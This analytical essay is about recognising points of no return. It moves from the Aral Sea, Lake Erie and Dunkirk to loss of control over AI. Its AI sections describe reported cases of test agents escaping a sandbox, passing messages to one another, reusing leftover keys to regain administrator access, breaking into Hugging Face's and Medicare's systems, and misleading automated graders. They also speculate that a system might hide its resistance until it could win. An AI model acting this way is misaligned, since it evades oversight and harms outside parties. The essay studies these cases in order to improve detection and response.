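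That declaration has held for 23 years. The dike, finished in 2005, stops water from the Syr Darya river draining south, and fish and fishermen have returned to the northern sea. According to the Central Asia Program, the northern sea's salinity in 2021 was 10 to 14 grams per litre. The western remnant of the southern sea had 170 grams per litre, about five times as much as the ocean.

But "impossible" here means impractical. National Geographic's *Can the Aral Sea be reborn?* reports that the rivers might reverse the losses before the end of the century if people left them alone. Vadim Sokolov, an official at the International Fund for Saving the Aral Sea, says that full restoration would require stopping all economic activity in the basin for at least 30 to 40 years, which he calls "unrealistic". Modernizing the irrigation canals would be cheaper but help less. It would save 12 cubic kilometres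 of water a year, over half the volume of the northern sea in 2021. Scientific American put the cost at $16 billion or more, and the governments concerned had neither the money nor the political will.

So restoration is physically possible, and the declaration is true only if we exclude options those governments would reject. Someone who reads only that restoration is "impossible" can't tell that cotton is the obstacle. The calculated climate deadlines also depend on which options are counted, but those researchers stated how fast they assumed governments would act.

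Whether a loss can be reversed also depends on the outcome sought. Keeping a living lake in the north of the Aral Sea was a different aim from refilling the whole sea, and it was still achievable in 2003. Kazakhstan had already built an earthen dike there in the early 1990s. A government that applied the general verdict on the Aral Sea to every part of it would have missed the chance to keep the northern lake alive.

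### Why these cases give no success rate

Three of these four declarations were at least partly wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often such declarations are wrong. Most well-known cases are known because the declaration was wrong, and I included the Aral Sea because that declaration was correct. Historians rarely write about a doctor who correctly says that a patient is past saving. If 900 of 1,000 declarations were correct, a writer looking for failures would still have 100 to choose from.

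Some statements remembered as false declarations of no return, such as the slogan "Lake Erie is a dead lake", were not declarations of that kind, and counting them would make experts look worse than they were. People often remember that experts wrote the lake off in the 1960s and that it then recovered. Time's *After decades of abuse, they are getting cleaner* recalls the slogan but names nobody who said that the lake was past saving. The Commercial Record's *Is Lake Erie a Dead Lake?* (1966) called its future as a freshwater resource uncertain. According to Rothman and Ronk, *LIFE* magazine even estimated in 1968 that nature would purify the lake in ten years if every sewage pipe were turned off. The lake did improve after cities spent billions on sewage treatment, though the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Weather Changes Mean More Dead Zones For Lake Erie* reports that phosphorus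 later rose again to 1970s levels.

Correct declarations are just as hard to count, because people who believe something is past saving usually stop trying to save it. It may then be lost whether or not they were right, as with the patients whose doctors stopped treatment.

A fair sample would have to start from the declarations instead of the outcomes, much as the study of State Department cables started from all the cables. Researchers might collect every statement in certain newspapers and journals over ten years that something was already past saving. Someone who didn't know what happened next would record which outcome, deadline, group and options each author had in mind. Hedged statements such as Reynaud's would need a probability to be scored as forecasts. The sample would also have to include crises in which nobody made such a declaration, to show how many points of no return people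 missed. With 100 usable declarations, the success rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

People have tried to restore many polluted lakes by cutting the inflow of nutrients. According to the National Academies Press, this is enough for some lakes, but in many others the plants, animals and sediments have changed so much that it isn't, at least within a reasonable time. The German forests therefore don't show that nature always recovers.

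### Why most declarations could be wrong

If real points of no return are rare, even good observers will make mostly false declarations. Suppose 1 in 100 crises is past the point of no return, and observers detect 90 per cent of these but wrongly declare 10 per cent of the rest to be past it. Out of 10,000 crises, they make 90 correct declarations and 990 false ones, so about 8 per cent of their declarations are correct.

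The result depends heavily on the share of crises that are past saving. If that share were 1 in 10, half of the same observers' declarations would be right. Nobody knows the true share for wars or ecosystems, so we can't tell how far to trust a declaration, even from someone with a good record of distinguishing crises that are past saving from those that aren't.

Observers can make fewer false declarations by waiting. Suppose they check each crisis once a month, with the same error rates each time, and declare it past saving only after several positive results in a row:

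| Positive checks required | Correct declarations | False declarations | Share correct | Lost cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 2 | 81 | 99 | 45.0% | 19 |
| 3 | 73 | 10 | 88.0% | 27 |
| 4 | 66 | 1 | 98.5% | 34 |

Waiting two more months raises the share of correct declarations from 8 to 88 per cent. But every correct declaration then comes two months later, and the observers miss 27 of the 100 lost cases instead of 10. Careful people name points of no return late because most early declarations are wrong. This reason for late recognition is independent of hindsight bias and Danto's argument.

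The table is based on the optimistic assumption that errors in different checks are independent. If one forester thinks that thin crowns mean a dying forest, a second who believes the same theory will make the same mistake about the same trees. When the errors are completely shared, four checks are no better than one, and the proportion of correct declarations stays at 8 per cent however long people wait. Looking at a different kind of evidence therefore helps more than collecting the same kind for another month.

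### What a mistake costs

How long to wait depends on what people will do with the answer. If they are deciding whether to give up, they should want to be nearly certain. Let P be the probability that a rescue is already impossible, c the cost of trying for another month, B the value of a rescue, and s the chance that another month's effort will succeed if a rescue is still possible. Trying is worthwhile as long as

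(1 − P)sB > c, or P < 1 − c/(sB).

If another month of trying costs £1 million and has a one in five chance of saving something worth £100 million, people should keep trying until P reaches 95 per cent. According to the table, they should continue after three positive checks and stop after four.

Winston Churchill argued in much this way in late May 1940, when the British war cabinet was divided over whether to explore peace terms. According to a passage by the historian Max Hastings on LitRes, Churchill said that if Britain was still unbeaten after two or three months, it would be no worse off than if it gave up at once. He thought c was small, so even a high probability of defeat was no reason to stop fighting. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, thought c was large, because Britain might get better terms before France left the war and German bombers reached the aircraft factories. The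 two men could have agreed on the chance of defeat and still disagreed about whether to explore peace terms.

A precaution needs much weaker evidence than a surrender does. Suppose that an evacuation plan costs £1 million to prepare and will save £100 million if the position is lost. The plan is worth preparing if the probability of that exceeds 1 per cent, so a single alarm with an 8 per cent chance of being right is more than enough to justify it, though far too weak to justify surrender.

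The British navy took such a precaution that month. According to the official history at ibiblio, Admiral Bertram Ramsay held a first meeting about a large evacuation from France on 20 May, when the need for one still seemed unlikely and the Channel ports were in Allied hands. By the evening of 26 May, when the evacuation order came, Dunkirk was the only northern port left. If the government had recognized sooner that it could not hold northern France, the army could have left from several ports. Ramsay started planning before the government was sure, and far fewer than the 338,000 soldiers who escaped might have got away if he had waited.

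## Whether loss of control over AI could be recognized at the time

Admiral Ramsay could plan an evacuation early because he knew which ports were still open. People who want to keep control over AI don't have comparable knowledge of which options remain. A flight crew can calculate its point of no return because the outcome and options are defined, the aircraft's behavior has been tested, and the crew can measure its current condition. For AI, researchers have proposed several outcomes and a list of options, but they know much less about where things stand now and how they will change.

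### What counts as losing control

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Whether OpenAI had lost control of them depends on how "loss of control" is defined.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. OpenAI had clearly lost control in this sense. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model. OpenAI had failed to direct its agents, but it could still shut them down.

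The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for policymakers, has a stricter definition. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The Hugging Face attack doesn't meet this definition. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The new wording can change the date on which control counts as lost, because a path may exist before anybody sees it. People who couldn't think of a way to regain control could have lost it under the 2025 definition, but under the 2026 definition they lose it only when any remaining way is extremely costly or none exists.

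*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single threshold with three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The Hugging Face attack was probably a deviation. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition, people will raise false alarms over minor incidents and miss early signs of serious ones. Their worry seems justified, since *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting round one of its own safeguards technically counts as a loss of control.

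*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that most of this literature never explains what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whether control has been lost therefore depends on whose goals are considered, and which ones. OpenAI lost control of a test but not of the company, while Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers although it had never run the agents. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. In one of the paper's examples, people swamp a court with AI-generated fake evidence, and the judges can no longer reliably reach a fair verdict.

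Anyone with access to the records can observe a failure to steer a system. But the strict definitions of loss of control also include a claim about every remaining way to regain it, which nobody can observe directly. Even a loss of control that meets these definitions isn't always a point of no return. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates the two cases in the 2026 definition. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people still need a plan for doing it. They have passed the point of no return only if regaining control would be impossible.

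### What is known about regaining control

Gruetzemacher proposes stopping an out-of-control system by attacking the data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots it depends on. The mildest measures are using automatic kill switches and isolating the system. Stronger ones include shutting down a country's networks and denying the system computing power. The most extreme is shutting off the power supply, which could also stop life-support equipment. After that, officials would have to find any dormant copies of the system before reconnecting anything.

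Nobody has tried the larger measures against an AI system, and some require several governments to act together. A government may be physically able to switch off its power grid but unwilling to do so on an uncertain warning. Gruetzemacher argues that securing supplies of food and medicine in advance would make officials more willing to authorize a shutdown, because the shutdown would do less harm. He also thinks that physical off-switches under human control, and hardware that requires authorization to operate, could make regaining control expensive rather than impossible in some cases, which would delay the point of no return.

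The dynamics, meaning how AI systems and institutions would respond to each attempt to regain control, are harder to establish. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI described in a technical report in August 2026, provides a little evidence. On 5 July, OpenAI took a shared software server offline after agents had overloaded it and taken it over. Early on 6 July, it started using a rebuilt server, with the routes it knew about closed. Less than two days later, agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through the new server. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The incomplete clean-ups that Gruetzemacher warns about have therefore happened in practice.

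The agents' behaviour also varied greatly with their instructions. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in customers' versions. This is encouraging for customers, but it means a model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

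A useful model would also have to predict human decisions. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the misbehaving agents. They could have stopped the test, but the staff on call advised that they needn't, and they didn't. Barrett and colleagues have adapted a method from safety engineering that looks for flaws in how people and machines control a process. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI with general human-level abilities.

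The last condition is a state that people can measure. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the 2026 safety report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system would resist shutdown in real use, that such a system would pass a test 80 per cent of the time, and that harmless systems always pass. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent. The summary also reports that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. That judgement dates from February 2026, but the July attack doesn't contradict it, because OpenAI could still stop its agents.

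### Russell's earlier threshold

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks an important threshold comes well before any loss of control over AI. People cross it when the time left before they lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to solve the control problem, which is how to keep very capable AI systems doing what people intend. In a podcast quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell calls this threshold "much more difficult to perceive" than the loss itself, and says most of the people he talks to think the threshold has already been crossed.

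The point of no return is the moment when the time left to prevent a loss of control over AI becomes shorter than the time needed to prevent it. No system fails and no alarm goes off that day, because the date when control would be lost and the date when preventive work would be finished are both still in the future.

If work on the control problem continues at a steady pace, L and S both shrink by a year every year. The threshold then gets closer only if something changes the pace, such as a company doubling its spending on more capable models or moving its safety researchers to other work. But if nobody is working on the problem, S stays the same while L shrinks, and the threshold will pass in a year when nothing unusual happens. Russell says that people at AI companies tell him they don't know how to solve the problem and are "not really even working on it".

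No one knows either duration. Suppose an expert thinks L could be anywhere from 3 to 15 years and S from 5 to 25, with every value equally likely and the two independent. The chance that the threshold has already passed is 79 per cent, and it rises to 83 per cent after another year without progress on the control problem. Another expert, who agrees about L but thinks a solution would take between 2 and 10 years, would initially put the chance at 26 per cent. The two could watch the same events for years without settling their disagreement. The opinions Russell has heard are presumably based on estimates of this kind, and the people he talks to may not be typical of the field.

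Crossing this threshold is a point of no return only if governments cannot lengthen L by slowing AI development and researchers cannot find a quicker solution. Russell says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to stop, but only if everyone else does. A single company may therefore be unable to lengthen L by much, but all of the companies together, or a few governments, still could.

Gardels says in his headline that the loss-of-control transition has begun, and he cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence. This goes further than the passage he quotes from Russell, which describes the transition as the time when people "no longer have a say in what happens". OpenAI still had a say in what happened.

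### Two incidents and their lags

The Hugging Face attack is a useful measure of recognition lag because OpenAI has published a detailed chronology:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start leaving messages for one another on a shared server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert, find the message board and let the test continue |
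| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the server offline, replaces it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents |

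OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognize its own part in the attack, or 55 days from when its staff first saw agents on the internet. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they made the connection by comparing their records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

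OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that signals generally look clearer afterwards, and a fair judgement of the decision on 27 June would consider how many similar alerts had proved harmless. But the staff already knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, which is much more than a vague warning. OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence for the system because OpenAI now knows what that attack looked like, and the next unfamiliar incident will be a better test.

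The second incident took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending found a way into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November:

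| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian authorities, on 10 September | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office, on 19 September | 9 |
| Total | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs. It then wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses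 "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the breach for most of the first 54 days. For the remaining 38 days, somebody knew but had not told everyone who needed to act. The length of a recognition lag therefore depends on whose knowledge is considered, much as the date of a point of no return depends on which people's options are considered.

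Neither incident was a point of no return. The portal is a single website, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patients' records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped the tests and then the model, though not instantly. By 23 July staff had reported that all use of the model family had been shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down too.

Two incidents are too few to show how long recognition usually takes. Undiscovered incidents have no measurable lag, so the known lags are probably shorter than the typical one. But staff might react faster to an apparent takeover than to an agent looking for test answers.

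### Records, confrontation and gradual dependence

AI systems leave better records than the ministers of 1914 did. OpenAI could date the first leak from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 GMT on 11 July. Its agents had sometimes tampered with their outputs to mislead automated graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors use, and the agents were quite explicit about these deceptions in their written reasoning. Records like these let investigators establish within weeks what happened, even if nobody understood it at the time.

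Outside investigators can check the company's account. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the sightings in May and June, when there was still plenty of time to prevent the attack.

People could also recognize a loss of control quickly if an AI system openly fought for control of networks or power stations. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic cases may often be easier to detect and verify than minor ones, though he warns that some could unfold faster than people can make decisions. But people could see that the system was resisting without knowing whether they could still win. A system capable of planning would have a reason to hide its resistance until it was likely to succeed, in which case people would recognize the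 danger promptly once the fight began but too late to regain control.

People might lose control of AI through gradual dependence, without any conflict. Barrett and colleagues describe passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Gruetzemacher includes cases where people rely on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off.

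Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule its operations. Forty of its employees could do the work by hand, but a fifth of them leave each year and nobody trains replacements. If the hospital needs at least 12 such people to run without the AI, it loses that ability in the sixth year, when the number falls from about 13 to about 10. Its waiting times might be excellent throughout, and the logs would contain no violations because the AI has done nothing forbidden. Waiting times are a lagging indicator, and Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the reasons why people fail to notice that they are losing control. The hospital could still recover if the remaining ten people taught others, but in a few more years it might have nobody left who could teach.

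### How early to act

People need time to recognize a problem, decide what to do and do it, so they have to start at least that long before the estimated point of no return. A driver likewise has to allow for the second it takes to react before braking.

Suppose an AI system escapes onto one computer, the number of computers it occupies doubles every week, and responders can shut down at most 1,000 at once. The point of no return comes after

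7 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 70 days.

OpenAI needed 18 days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to shut down the last version of the model it found. A response that fast would come 52 days before the 70-day point of no return, while the 88 days it took to close the Medicare portal would be 18 days too long. If responders could shut down 10,000 computers, ten times as many, they would have about 93 days, a gain of only 23. Responding 23 days sooner would help just as much and might well be cheaper. But if the number of computers doubled every day instead of every week, the point of no return would come after 10 days, and both responses would be far too slow.

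These numbers hold only if the responders know the doubling time. They would be guessing, so they should base their margin on the earliest plausible date, not the most likely one. In most cases the margin will look excessive, because the point of no return will turn out to have been later than that date.

### Which options have to survive

People can't watch for the loss of every option, but they can list particular options they want to keep and test them regularly. An AI company might require its staff to be able to find and stop every running version of a model within an hour. A hospital might require itself to be able to operate for a week without its AI. A failed test would reveal a loss that had gone unnoticed and show roughly when it happened. If the hospital tests itself every three months, it will discover a lost ability within three months, and after about six weeks on average. The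 hospital with 40 trained employees would find out in its sixth year, while it still had people who could teach.

A written list also settles some arguments in advance. If officials record which outcome they want to avoid and which options they are relying on, nobody can later redefine either to fit what happened.

Stix and colleagues expect society eventually to enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Permissions are fairly easy to check, so an official could record each one as it was granted and ask whether anybody could still withdraw it.

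If a system cooperates when staff practise shutting it down, they learn little about shutting down a system that resists, for the same reason that good behaviour under test is weak evidence of how a system will behave otherwise. Tests of manual skills, physical switches and emergency supplies are easier to trust because they don't depend on the system's cooperation.

### Paying for false alarms

In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they receive a severe warning and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

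The new rule will cause many unnecessary pauses, but like Ramsay's early planning, a pause can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. A less obvious problem is that staff may stop taking alarms seriously after a long run of false ones. The company can measure this by including occasional drills among the real alarms and recording how people respond.

Shutting down a country's networks on such weak evidence would be reckless, because people could die. The more harm a measure would do and the harder it would be to reverse, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Slight evidence may justify isolating one system, but switching off the power supply requires strong evidence that leaving it on would be worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for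 conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Easily reversible measures make the dilemma less severe, because a mistake lasts only until somebody discovers it. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers modelled on stock exchanges' trading halts, and thinks that companies and governments could introduce them now with little political difficulty. He reserves harsher measures for systems that actively resist control. These measures need national-security-level authorization, and governments can decide in advance who may give it and on what evidence.
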